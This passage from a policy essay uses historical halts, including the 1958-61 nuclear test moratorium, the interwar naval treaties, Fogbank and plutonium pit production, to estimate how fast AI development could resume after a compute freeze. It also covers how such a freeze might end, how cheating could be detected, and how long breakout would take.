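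The graph that looks most like an overhang shows how much data optical fibre could carry and how far. Progress followed a clear trend, paused, then quickly returned to the trend. Heninger rejects it as an example because the pause came from the technology itself rather than a ban. Most new generations of fibre needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a bigger gain. Particle accelerators have a similar history, also without a ban. Each design gave diminishing returns until physicists invented a better one, and the record energies form three S-shaped curves between about 1930 and 2010.

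Prohibition, which lasted from 1920 to 1933, was a genuine ban that the United States completely reversed. Manufacturing improved at home during those years and distillers kept working abroad, so the cost of alcohol might have fallen suddenly when the ban ended. Heninger could not find comparable cost data from before and after. He did find that Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest such a fall. But this is weak evidence either way, because the ban ended during the worst of the Great Depression, when people had less money to spend on drink.

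Heninger's last example is what people expect of nuclear power. American nuclear plants were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s, before tighter safety rules helped reverse the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say that looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to 1960s levels. Nobody predicts a millionfold drop, which is roughly what the old trend would have produced had it continued to the present. Heninger admits that it probably would not have continued. He fitted the line to only four years of data, and the cost of concrete and steel alone would keep a reactor from becoming a million times cheaper. The example is a fair warning against assuming that a trend continues unseen during a halt, but it provides little evidence about how fast a restarted industry could move.

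Heninger found no good example of overhang in his search, though he still thinks a pause in AI could produce one.

### How much the survey can show

Most of the several hundred graphs could not have shown an overhang. A graph is a fair test only if an outside force stopped the technology, its inputs kept improving, and the force then went away. If all 135 database entries had met those conditions and none had shown catch-up, we could be fairly confident that catch-up follows fewer than about 2% of such pauses. If only five met them, finding no catch-up would be consistent with a rate as high as 45%. Heninger does not count the fair tests, but he discusses only a handful of outside interruptions.

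The evidence is limited partly because governments rarely reverse a technology ban completely. Bans tend to persist or leave strict rules behind. Many of the graphs also show no clear trend before the pause, so nobody can tell whether later growth returned to the earlier one. Most of the case studies include only record performances, so they may miss steady improvement in ordinary products.

The biggest difference between AI and these technologies is how quickly its main input improves. By a rough calculation, the jet engine in the record-breaking car of 1965 delivered about ten times the power of the two piston engines in the 1939 car, a gain that took 26 years. At the rate Epoch AI measured in the year to November 2026, AI compute grows tenfold in under two and a half years. Few of the technologies in the database probably depended so heavily on an input improving so fast, so a pause of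 a few years would have created much less overhang.

The survey shows that catch-up is not automatic. It contains almost no cases in which a fast-improving input kept growing through the pause, so it cannot show that catch-up is rare under those conditions. Individual halts are better evidence on that question, but the survey omits one of the best documented.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

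The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Neither tested again for 34 months, until the Soviet Union resumed on September 1, 1961, and set off 45 explosions in 65 days. Fourteen were larger than a megaton, and one was the largest bomb ever exploded.

The fullest account of the American side is Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). William Ogle, a physicist, led the test division at Los Alamos, one of the two main American weapons laboratories, and four colleagues completed the book after his death. They had all spent much of their careers on nuclear tests, and they argue in an epilogue that the country could not do without testing, so the book's conclusions call for more caution than its dates.

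The moratorium stopped little except explosions. Scientists on both sides kept designing weapons, and engineers kept improving missiles. In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told an American official that his scientists wanted to try a 100-megaton bomb. He said they already had rockets that could lift it but needed to test the bomb itself. The moratorium resembled an AI training cap, because the inputs and the research continued while the largest experiments stopped.

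The Soviet Union also prepared in secret. According to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, Khrushchev told the weapons scientists in July, less than two months before the first explosion, to prepare for tests that autumn. Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva at the time. American officials found secret preparation much harder. In August they put off drilling new test holes because the public might find out, and they were still planning to buy the cable that would carry measurements from the bombs.

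Even so, the United States exploded a bomb underground in Nevada two weeks after the first Soviet test. It could do so because the laboratories had found other work for their test staff. Some had been developing nuclear rockets, some studying how to dig canals with nuclear explosives, and others learning to detect secret tests by their seismic waves. This work kept contractors, weather forecasters and radiation-safety crews busy at the Nevada site. Much of it also required digging, and by August 1961 the site had about 20,000 feet of tunnel and four test holes, each 500 feet deep.

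The site resumed testing quickly but was poorly prepared. An August review had found that it could manage perhaps four tests with good measurements, and that more cable might take several months to arrive. After the Soviet Union announced its return to testing, the official in charge told the laboratories that meeting the schedule mattered more than learning anything from the first test. The senior staff at Los Alamos unanimously called the plan "insane", partly because it risked having America test before the Soviet Union did. In the second week of September, somebody cut a cable with a blade, and the site urgently needed 10,000 feet of a particular type to replace it.

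Atmospheric testing took far longer to resume. The military had disbanded the task force that ran tests in the Pacific and dismantled most of the test site there. Kennedy also hesitated for months over the politics of new fallout. American tests in the Pacific resumed in late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet series began, and the most difficult ones went badly. On the first attempt at a high-altitude test called Bluegill, the radar lost track of the missile and the commander destroyed the warhead in flight. The next missile, used for a different test, blew up 59 seconds after launch. Bluegill succeeded on the fourth attempt, in late October.

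Test counts give a rough idea of how far each side caught up, although they are a poor measure of progress in weapons. The Soviet Union carried out 34 tests in 1958. At that rate it would have carried out about 142 between November 1958 and the end of 1962. It carried out 138, all of them in the last 16 months, so by this measure it almost completely made up for the pause. This is about as close as any historical case comes to the catch-up model. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, a rate that would have produced about 320 over the same period, but it carried out only 106. The 1958 rate exaggerates the American shortfall, because the United States had hurried through many tests that year knowing that a moratorium was coming.

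Both sides had untested ideas ready when nuclear testing resumed. American laboratories had developed about 30 weapons during the moratorium and were anxious to test them, according to Time's *The Atom*. Soviet scientists evidently learned a lot from their tests. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported in early 1962 that a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had concluded that the Soviets were catching up with the United States in many areas.

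The expected gains from new nuclear tests were small by the standards of AI. In July 1961 the director of Los Alamos and a senior colleague guessed that new tests might double the yield of large weapons for a given weight and make small ones somewhat more efficient. By comparison, Logan's corrected estimate for a three-year AI training cap was a factor of 1,728.

Some of the stored ideas also turned out to be wrong. The weapons tested in the Pacific in 1962 mostly worked, but underground tests over the following years revealed faults in several designs that the laboratories had approved without a test. A deputy director of Los Alamos told Congress in 1985 that his colleagues had trusted their calculations too much, though he had an interest in saying so because Congress was considering a test ban. Since the mid-1990s, American laboratories have used far better computers to vouch for their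 weapons every year without nuclear tests. But those weapons were based on designs that had already been tested, whereas the first company to train a much larger model after a freeze would be using methods untested at that scale.

The United States later paid to stay ready to resume testing. When it signed the 1963 treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones, the government promised to maintain the ability to resume the banned tests promptly. The air force kept special aircraft for the purpose, and crews practised with scientists from the laboratories. Funding gradually went to other programmes, and the effort had in practice ended by 1975, when President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the promise. Ten years later, Ogle's colleagues wrote that the military no longer had the expertise to run such tests. Readiness had lasted about 12 years, even though the country was rich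 and believed its main rival might cheat.

### British battleships after the naval treaties

The naval treaties between the world wars stopped production as well as experiments. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed at Washington to limit their fleets and, with a few exceptions, to build no new battleships for ten years. A later treaty extended the ban to the end of 1936. Britain used its exception to complete two battleships in 1927 and then built no others for almost a decade.

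Battleships need thick armour plate and very large guns, which have few other uses. Mergers reduced Britain's armour makers from five to three. The Admiralty paid to preserve some idle plant, but not enough for rearmament, and in 1938 Britain had to order armour for cruisers and aircraft carriers from Czechoslovakia. Heavy gun turrets were an even tighter bottleneck, because only a few workshops could build such huge machines.

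Shipyards started the battleship King George V on the first day after the ban expired and finished it almost four years later, in December 1940. Before the First World War, they had built the Queen Elizabeth in a little over two years. Lost capacity explains only part of the difference, because the newer ship was larger and more complicated, and late changes to its turrets caused some of the delay. The new turrets worked badly at first. When the King George V's sister ship Prince of Wales fought the German battleship Bismarck in May 1941, civilian technicians from the manufacturer were still on board trying to fix its turrets.

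Britain partly avoided the wait for new turrets by reusing old ones. For the battleship Vanguard, begun in 1941, designers used four turrets that the navy had removed from two older ships in the 1920s and stored. The turrets were a generation out of date. A government that had stored old AI chips might likewise use them rather than wait for new ones.

Britain had kept some of the skills needed for battleships. Its yards kept building cruisers and modernising old battleships, and metallurgists improved armour plate even while factories made little of it. Britain therefore resumed with better plate and engines than in the 1920s, but with less capacity to make heavy equipment. It still completed five new battleships by the summer of 1942, compared with the ten ships of the two main classes that its yards had completed between 1912 and 1917.

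America's surge in aircraft carrier building during the Second World War mainly shows how much a rich country can build when it is at war and its shipyards are working, although it looks like catch-up after the treaty limits. The United States had seven large carriers when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and over the next four years it completed more than two dozen large and medium-sized ones, along with many small ones. These carriers benefited from the enormous improvement in aircraft between the wars, from biplanes to fast monoplanes. But the treaty limits had expired five years before the attack, and America would never have built so many carriers in peacetime. Tonnage figures for whole navies can't settle whether there was catch-up, because they mix warships with supply vessels and appear to be badly wrong in places.

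### A forgotten warhead material

Shipbuilders could still make some armour after the treaties, though not enough, but the American nuclear weapons programme entirely lost the ability to make a classified material code-named Fogbank. The material is used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. In 2000 it decided to resume production to refurbish the warheads, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

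By then few people knew how, because the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons programme, had kept few records and almost all the experts had retired or left, according to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*. The GAO also found that the agency spent $69 million on the production problems and that the first refurbished warhead was a year late, in September 2008.

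Better records would have helped only partly. When engineers rebuilt the process, the new material did not match the old. They eventually found that the original ingredients had contained an impurity that Fogbank needed, and that modern purification was removing it. The workers of the 1980s could not have recorded the impurity's importance because they did not know about it. A chip factory that changed suppliers could have the same problem.

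Critics argue that bad management did as much damage as lost skill. The Arms Control Association attributes the late warhead to an unrealistic timetable, disputes over safety procedures and poor oversight. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes a similar argument, with some justification, since the GAO found that the agency had a plan for exactly this risk but failed to carry it out. The Center also notes that production had been succeeding since spring 2008.

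The one-year delay understates how much the halt set back production, because the original schedule already allowed about seven years. Resuming production took about eight years from the decision in 2000, even though the country had made the material routinely in the 1980s and the government had money, a working chemical industry and samples of the finished product.

### Plutonium pits

Production of plutonium pits, the hollow cores of nuclear weapons, has restarted even more slowly. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made more than a thousand pits a year at its peak. The government halted production there in 1989 after federal agents raided the site over environmental crimes.

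Los Alamos still had a working plutonium laboratory and people who knew how to use it. In 2003 it made a pit that met the specifications for one type of warhead. It then needed four more years to certify the design for use, because it could no longer test one by exploding it. It made about 30 and stopped. Congress later ordered the weapons programme to produce at least 80 a year by 2030, a deadline that officials soon admitted they would miss. Los Alamos finished its first approved pit for a new warhead in October 2024, 35 years after Rocky Flats stopped production. By then the estimated cost of a second plant, in South Carolina, had reached $18 billion to $25 billion.

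The government had built Rocky Flats far more quickly. It announced the project in 1951, and the plant was making weapon parts within about two years. But the builders of the 1950s thought a war might be coming and had few safety rules to follow. Their successors felt little urgency because they had thousands of spare pits from dismantled weapons, and politicians cancelled two planned factories. Low priority and stricter rules therefore explain most of the 35 years. Forgetting was a smaller factor, since the small team at Los Alamos had kept enough skill to make a good pit within 14 years of the shutdown, despite limited funding.

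The two cases suggest that a small working group can preserve the ability to make a few units of a technology, but is less likely to preserve the ability to make thousands, which requires factories, suppliers and a large trained staff. For AI chips, the ability to produce in large numbers is more important.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the world could partly forget how to make nuclear weapons, much as a country can forget how to make one warhead material. Much of what designers know is tacit, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and they pass it on by working together. If design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, people who wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old diagrams. A pause of about two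 generations might be long enough for this to happen.

The book version, a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, supports this with three kinds of evidence. One is that the original bomb-makers badly underestimated the job. By 1943 physicists understood the principles of an atomic bomb well, and one future Nobel laureate warned a friend not to join Los Alamos because designing the weapon would be too easy. An early plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems such as casting explosives without bubbles.

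MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed almost 50 current and former members of the weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they still relied on judgement learned from senior colleagues and tests. They considered a prediction pretty good if the actual yield was within 25% of it. As with Ogle's colleagues, some may have exaggerated the importance of judgement because they opposed a test ban, but the minority who supported a ban agreed that judgement mattered.

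The third kind of evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the bomb. The Soviet Union had detailed plans from a spy, Klaus Fuchs, and still had to repeat most of the experiments. Britain had more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and they wrote a manual from memory. But Britain took five years to build its version, longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a complete, proven design, and Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it.

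These development times are hard to interpret because the later programmes also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, and most had less money and less urgency than America had in 1943. The times are evidence that copying a bomb is hard, but not that it is as hard as inventing one.

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves give three reasons why a second invention might be easier than the first. People would know that a bomb was possible, which would make governments more willing to pay for one and would save scientists from exploring dead ends. Useful skills would survive in other industries, such as nuclear power and mining with explosives. And a new bomb-maker might settle for a crude bomb, though nobody knows whether a simple one built without specialists would work. A new programme could also buy computers and precision equipment that early programmes had to build themselves. But Iraq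 bought a great deal of such equipment from the 1970s onward and still had no bomb by 1991, largely for lack of skilled people.

The hydrogen bomb is the best evidence that knowing something is possible helps people build it. American scientists doubted for years that their early designs would work. Four countries are known to have later gone from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of them did so faster than the United States.

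All of these reasons apply more strongly to AI than to bombs. After a freeze, everyone would know that large models work and roughly how much compute they had needed. Programmers, statisticians and makers of ordinary chips would still be practising related skills. A crude version would be useful, since a company could start with a smaller model on older chips and improve from there. And unlike a bomb, a trained model could be copied by anyone who had kept one, even if they didn't understand how it was made.

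*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) extends the idea of uninvention from designers to the whole system around a weapon, including its materials, institutions and public meaning. On this view, tacit knowledge erodes along with everything that supports it. This fits AI better than a focus on individual experts, because a lasting halt would probably depend at least as much on losing suppliers, investors and career paths as on forgetting techniques.

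### What made some restarts fast

The table compares the restarts with what people were doing before the halt.

| Case | What kept improving | Skills kept in use | Speed of restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | Jet engines | Aircraft engineering | Very fast for two years, then another pause |
| Soviet nuclear tests | Weapon designs, missiles | Weapon design and secret test preparation | Much faster than before the halt |
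| American tests in Nevada | Weapon designs, computer models | Tunnelling, seismic work and other related projects | First test in two weeks, with poor measurements |
| American tests in the Pacific | Weapon designs, missiles | Few test operations | Almost eight months, then repeated failures |
| British battleships | Armour quality, engines | Cruiser building and refits | About four years a ship, up from just over two |
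| Fogbank | Chemical purification | Almost none | About eight years from decision to production |
| Plutonium pits | Computer models | A small plutonium laboratory | 14 years to the first good pit, decades to volume production |

The two American test programmes make the most useful comparison because both stopped for the same 34 months. The Nevada programme kept its staff working on related projects and restarted in two weeks. The Pacific organisation broke up, and its restart took about 16 times as long. The Pacific tests were also slowed by politics and harder to carry out, so the ratio exaggerates the effect of keeping staff at work. Even so, keeping them was probably the main reason Nevada could restart so quickly.

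Across the cases, restarts were fast when people had kept practising something similar and the equipment already existed, and slow when somebody had to rebuild a production line. This supports the earlier distinction between types of AI freeze. When a training cap ended, companies would be in a position similar to the Soviet Union's in 1961. After a dismantling of the chip industry, they would be closer to the engineers who had to remake Fogbank, but would have to recover thousands of processes at once.

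Motive also made a large difference. Governments that feared war gave their full attention to the Soviet tests and the British battleships, but not to the pits. A government that broke an AI freeze would presumably be in a hurry, so the pit programme's 35 years is a poor forecast, and Fogbank's eight years may also be too long.

These seven restarts were picked because they differ, so they cannot show how often a halt ends in a jump. They are also better evidence of how fast a technology restarts than of how large a jump might follow. No input in the table grew a hundredfold during the halt, as compute would by 2033 under Plan A. Most of the halts were also partial. Engineers who remade Fogbank could buy equipment from an industry that had never stopped, and the Soviet Union paused its tests for less than three years. A worldwide AI freeze lasting decades might destroy far more skill than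 any of these halts did.

None of the restarted technologies could help with its own recovery. Surviving AI models could help with the research, so an AI industry with enough working chips might recover faster than any of these precedents suggest.

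## How a freeze ends and how quickly stored capability can be used

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests quickly in 1961 partly because it chose the date and kept its preparations secret. A party to an AI freeze could likewise prepare in secret and choose when to break it. The freeze could also end on schedule, or weaken slowly until nobody obeyed it. How it ends affects who can use the stored capability and how long everyone else has to react.

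| Ending | Who moves first | Warning for others | Who can use what is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned gradual lifting | The body that governs the freeze | Months or years | Everyone, a step at a time |
| Expiry | Nobody, because the freeze ends for all on the same day | Years, if renewal looks unlikely | Everyone at once, though some will have prepared better |
| Open withdrawal | One power | The notice period, if that power respects it | The power that leaves, then any others that follow |
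| Discovery of a secret programme | The cheat, perhaps years earlier | None before the discovery | The cheat, until others restart |
| Slow erosion | Whoever is most willing to bend the rules | Many small signs | Mostly the rule-benders, a little at a time |

### Endings that everyone can see coming

Governments could lift a training cap in steps, each of which would release only part of the overhang. If they raised the cap tenfold a year, it would take three years to go from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Researchers could study each generation of models before the next arrived, and nobody would gain much by moving first.

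The hard part is agreeing when to take each step. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and broadly agree that their methods work. Scher and colleagues also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI further. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the wording of such conditions whether or not the danger had passed. Opponents of AI might also try to prolong a freeze that was no longer needed.

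Finke compared treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set out how the treaty would end once it had succeeded. Most of their exit clauses are for members that want to leave early. Finke proposes that an AI agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A failed negotiation could therefore end the restrictions abruptly instead of lifting them gradually.

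A fixed expiry date gives everyone plenty of warning, but companies that expected no renewal could use that time to buy chips, collect training data and plan large runs, then all start on the same day. Governments often decide on renewal late. For example, the United States and Russia extended New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, just before it would have expired in 2021. Companies that could not predict the decision would probably prepare for the freeze to end.

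### How long bans last

In the AI Impacts article that looked for earlier overhangs, Heninger doubts that a ban would end on time. The political coalition that won the ban would still exist as the end date approached, and it would be defending the status quo. The banned industry would have less money and influence than before. Even parties that win elections on a promise to repeal a law often struggle to do so.

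When bans do end, other rules tend to replace them. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year, scientists replaced the halt with strict guidelines. They have since relaxed some of the guidelines, but regulation is still tighter than it was before 1974. If an AI freeze ended this way, the new rules might prevent developers from ever using much of the overhang all at once.

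The argument fits a national law better than a treaty between rivals, because one government can wreck a treaty but repealing a law takes a majority. Stein-Perlman, also of AI Impacts, lists several ways a training cap could disappear suddenly. For example, a court might strike it down, or a government might panic about a rival's progress, as America did when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957.

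The treaties in Finke's survey provide evidence both for and against a freeze lasting decades. Four of them limited the great powers' own arsenals, and all four have ended. The Washington Naval Treaty lasted about 14 years, the nuclear treaties START and New START about 15 each, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty 30. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970, but it mainly restrains countries that had no nuclear weapons. An AI freeze would bind the leading powers, so the first four are the better guide, and a freeze meant to last several decades would have to last longer than most or all of them did.

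The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, and no member has withdrawn, but Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that Russia had violated it. A treaty can stay in force long after a member stops obeying it, so even if an AI agreement remained in force, that would not prove that AI progress had stopped.

Governments can also reverse their decisions about AI within weeks. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) confirmed that access had returned by July 1. According to Sobhan's *US lifts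 restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The order halted the use of two finished models but did not tell Anthropic to stop training or research. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that all its other models stayed available. The order did cover the company's own foreign employees, which may have slowed some work, but 18 days of that would leave little to catch up on. The episode is useful mainly as evidence of speed, since the government reversed its decision in under three weeks and Anthropic had two very capable models back in service a day later.

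### Withdrawal, cheating and erosion

Most arms treaties require a member to give notice before leaving. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years, so Japan's notice in December 1934 gave Britain time to design its new battleships before the limits expired. The nuclear treaties required three to six months.

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI agreement. Finke reasons that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to match its members, but would then need a data centre to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members could withdraw in time to stay ahead. But a member that withdraws might already have data centres full of chips. It could spend the four months preparing a training run, or ignore the notice period altogether. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty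 in 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect, and in 2003 claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

A country running a secret programme gives no notice. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a call from the executive council. But the council could make that call only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal might end the freeze even if nothing prohibited were happening at the site. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to choose between letting a suspected covert project continue and leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

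How long others have to catch a cheating country may depend on when the cheating starts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances in secret, partly through its own research and by copying what the leader already knows. Copying helps less as the gap closes, so the follower makes most of its final progress through its own research. If it starts cheating when the pause begins, it takes 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, which speeds up the follower's research, so it needs only 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

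The leader has to detect the cheating and restart its own programme within that time. An inspection system that needs ten months to find a secret project is therefore good enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Inspectors can compensate by monitoring more closely, but that costs more. Monitoring strict enough to deter cheating stops being worth the cost after about 19 months, given the costs and benefits Gan assumes.

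That date should not be taken literally, because Gan chose illustrative costs and benefits and assumed that compute doubles every six months. Epoch AI measured a doubling time of about nine months in the year to November 2026. The general point is more convincing and applies to any freeze that lets the number of chips grow. In Gan's model, a freeze that also stopped new chips would keep the follower's catch-up time constant.

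A follower that overtakes a paused leader can still lose the race. In one of Gan's examples, the follower cheats throughout a three-year pause and passes the leader's frozen level. After restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts, because its research is so much faster. The leader makes progress in 3.6 months that would have taken 18 months without the pause. The follower's head start matters most if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

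A freeze that erodes slowly might attract less attention than one that ends abruptly. Several members of the naval treaty violated its spirit or its limits before it ended. In an AI freeze, a company might relabel forbidden work as safety research, or an inspector might accept an incomplete count of chips. The stored capability would be used gradually, so a sudden jump would be less likely, but other governments would have no obvious moment to act.

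Better algorithms could cause the same erosion without anyone cheating. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If the draft's research ban failed and algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a single H100 could do the work of those 16 in about two and a half years.

### Breakout time when chips survive

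Breakout time is the time between a party's decision to abandon a freeze and its first dangerous system. Other countries can prevent that system only if they notice and respond within that time. Nobody knows how capable a system must be to count as dangerous, so any timetable needs an arbitrary target. A reasonable one is a training run of 10^27 FLOP by a country that has obeyed a cap of 10^24.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a country would need about 320,000 H100s to finish the run in three months. Newer chips are faster, so it would need fewer of them.

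If the chips already sit together in data centres, the country only has to switch them from running models for customers to training. There is no good published figure for how long this takes. Companies routinely move chips between the two jobs, so it could take a few days. But a very large training run needs fast connections among all the chips, which a data centre built only to serve customers might lack. A month would be a reasonable allowance for rewiring.

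Scattered chips take longer to use. A government using the small collections that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would have to gather 20,000 sets of 16 chips, which would be hard to hide. It would also need a building, cooling and roughly half a gigawatt of electricity. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Finke, the fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site would take 12 months. Both figures are for a working industry with power available, so a country that first had to build power stations could wait considerably longer.

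Breakout time could be close to zero if a dangerous model already existed and the freeze only stopped people from running it. This is why Scher and colleagues want to halt AI development before that point, since inspectors would otherwise have to police everyday use as well as training. A country might also skip the giant training run and use existing AI systems for research. That would probably be the faster route under Plan A, which would leave the world with a vast number of chips and AI systems that can do research as well as the best humans.

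### Why a very large run might fail

The training run would take three months only if it worked on the first attempt. A team that had trained nothing above 10^24 FLOP for ten years would be attempting a run a thousand times larger, and might not produce a good model even with enough chips.

Hardware faults are one likely cause of trouble. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, faulty GPUs and memory interrupted the run about once every six hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 320,000 chips would be interrupted every 18 minutes. If each interruption stopped the whole run for ten minutes, Meta would have lost about 3% of its time, and the larger run would lose more than a third. Engineers can write software that works around a broken chip without stopping the others, but they learn which faults it must handle by operating large clusters.

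The team would also have to choose the model's size and training settings from experiments on much smaller models. OpenAI's mistaken 2020 advice on model size came partly from such extrapolation. The Chinchilla correction implies that a run with a thousand times the compute needs a model about 32 times as large and about 32 times as much training data, which someone would have to find and clean in advance.

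If gw's account is right, OpenAI's two-year pretraining delay shows that even a leading lab with plenty of chips and experienced staff can struggle. But the delayed gains then arrived within months.

The usual way to reduce these risks is to increase the size of runs in stages, though Stein-Perlman does not know how much each stage helps the next. On 320,000 H100s, an intermediate run of 10^25 FLOP would take less than a day and one of 10^26 about nine days. Finding out what went wrong in each would take most of the time. The two runs would add about ten days to the timetable if everything worked, but about four months if each needed two months of diagnosis and repetition.

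A lack of intermediate experience therefore seems likely to cause a delay of months rather than years, as long as some people remember how to do large runs. Even a four-month delay matters, because it could double the time other governments have to respond. After a freeze of several decades, there might be nobody left who had managed such a run, and the delay could be much longer. Surviving AI models could help find faults, but their training data would cover only runs that people had described before the freeze.

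### Breakout time when chips and factories are gone

In a world without AI chips, a government would have to make them before it could do any of this. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned existing chips and their supply chain, a country might need "a decade or more" to rebuild the infrastructure. Given how long each step takes, this estimate seems realistic, perhaps a little optimistic.

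| Step | Chips survive | Chips and supply chain gone |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of toolmakers and suppliers | Not needed | Most of a decade |
| Building fabs and reaching good yields | Not needed | 3 to 6 years |
| Building data centres | Not needed if chips are already together, otherwise 4 to 12 months | 4 to 12 months, while fabs are starting up |
| Switching chips to training | A few days to a month | Not needed |
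| Intermediate runs and fault-finding | 10 days to 4 months | 4 months or more |
| Training run of 10^27 FLOP | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | About 3.5 to 8 months, or 7 to 19 if chips are scattered | About 11 to 16 years |

If governments had scrapped the chips but maintained the fabs and their suppliers, a restart might take 1 to 2 years and the whole breakout about 1.5 to 2.5 years. So most of the protection in the right-hand column comes from dismantling the chip industry rather than from scrapping the chips.

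Once a fab was working well, it would not have to run for long to make many chips. A silicon wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. Even if only a third of them worked, a fab that processed 600,000 wafers a year could make 320,000 good ones in ten days. Memory and packaging would probably delay the finished product for longer. Other governments would therefore have to act while the industry was still rebuilding, because a huge stock of chips could follow soon after a fab was working.

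Other countries should at least have time to notice if a country starts rebuilding its chip industry. The work would go on for years, and the country could not easily hide new toolmakers, a new fab and the thousands of people who work in them. But a country that breaks out using chips it has already installed might need no new construction.

A determined government could take less time than the 11-year lower figure by using surviving deep-ultraviolet machines to make older kinds of chip and accepting a smaller training run. The table also assumes that the country starts with nothing. A country that had hidden a few hundred thousand H100s during the dismantling could break out on the timetable in the left-hand column, while its rivals faced the timetable in the right-hand column.

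Leaving chips in place, by contrast, could allow many parties to break out within months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but would still keep existing chips so that people could go on using today's AI. They rely on inspectors to detect a breakout early and on governments to stop it.

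## Whether a late jump would be worse than no freeze

If a country could build a dangerous system within months of leaving a freeze, governments have good reason to design the freeze carefully. They have reason to avoid one altogether only if its collapse would leave the world in more danger than if AI had never stopped improving. Some critics of a pause think it would. Their argument has five premises:

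1. The freeze ends before anyone knows how to make very powerful AI safe.
2. It ends abruptly.
3. By then, developers have chips or methods that the freeze has kept them from using.
4. They can quickly turn these into much more capable AI.
5. Rushing through the dangerous range costs more safety than the delay gained.

The dangerous range runs from the first AI systems that could plausibly cause a global catastrophe to systems so powerful that people could no longer correct them or shut them down.

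All five premises have to be true. Someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole argument a 17% chance. Even so, a 17% chance of great harm can outweigh an 83% chance of a modest benefit.

### Whether the freeze ends, and how suddenly

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, expected governments to pause AI software but not hardware, because GPUs have so many other uses. The computation a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years. If the pause ended all at once, developers could immediately use the better chips to train stronger models. Belrose thinks a badly run pause would probably add more risk this way than the extra safety research would remove, but does not estimate either amount.

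One reply to premise 1 is that a freeze might last until AI is safe, or forever. The record of arms treaties between great powers makes it doubtful that a freeze would last several decades if it needed to, but technology bans can also last longer than they are needed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worries that a short moratorium could become permanent. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, though perhaps not if a single body controlled the technology. Critics can reasonably fear both a permanent freeze and a sudden collapse, but since only one can happen, those who give more weight to permanence must give less to overhang.

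On premise 2, Belrose expects the pause to end rapidly or haphazardly. The end date would become the subject of a political fight with little connection to safety research, and countries outside the pause would force a decision by catching up. Lifting the pause in stages would help only partly, because the hardware available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

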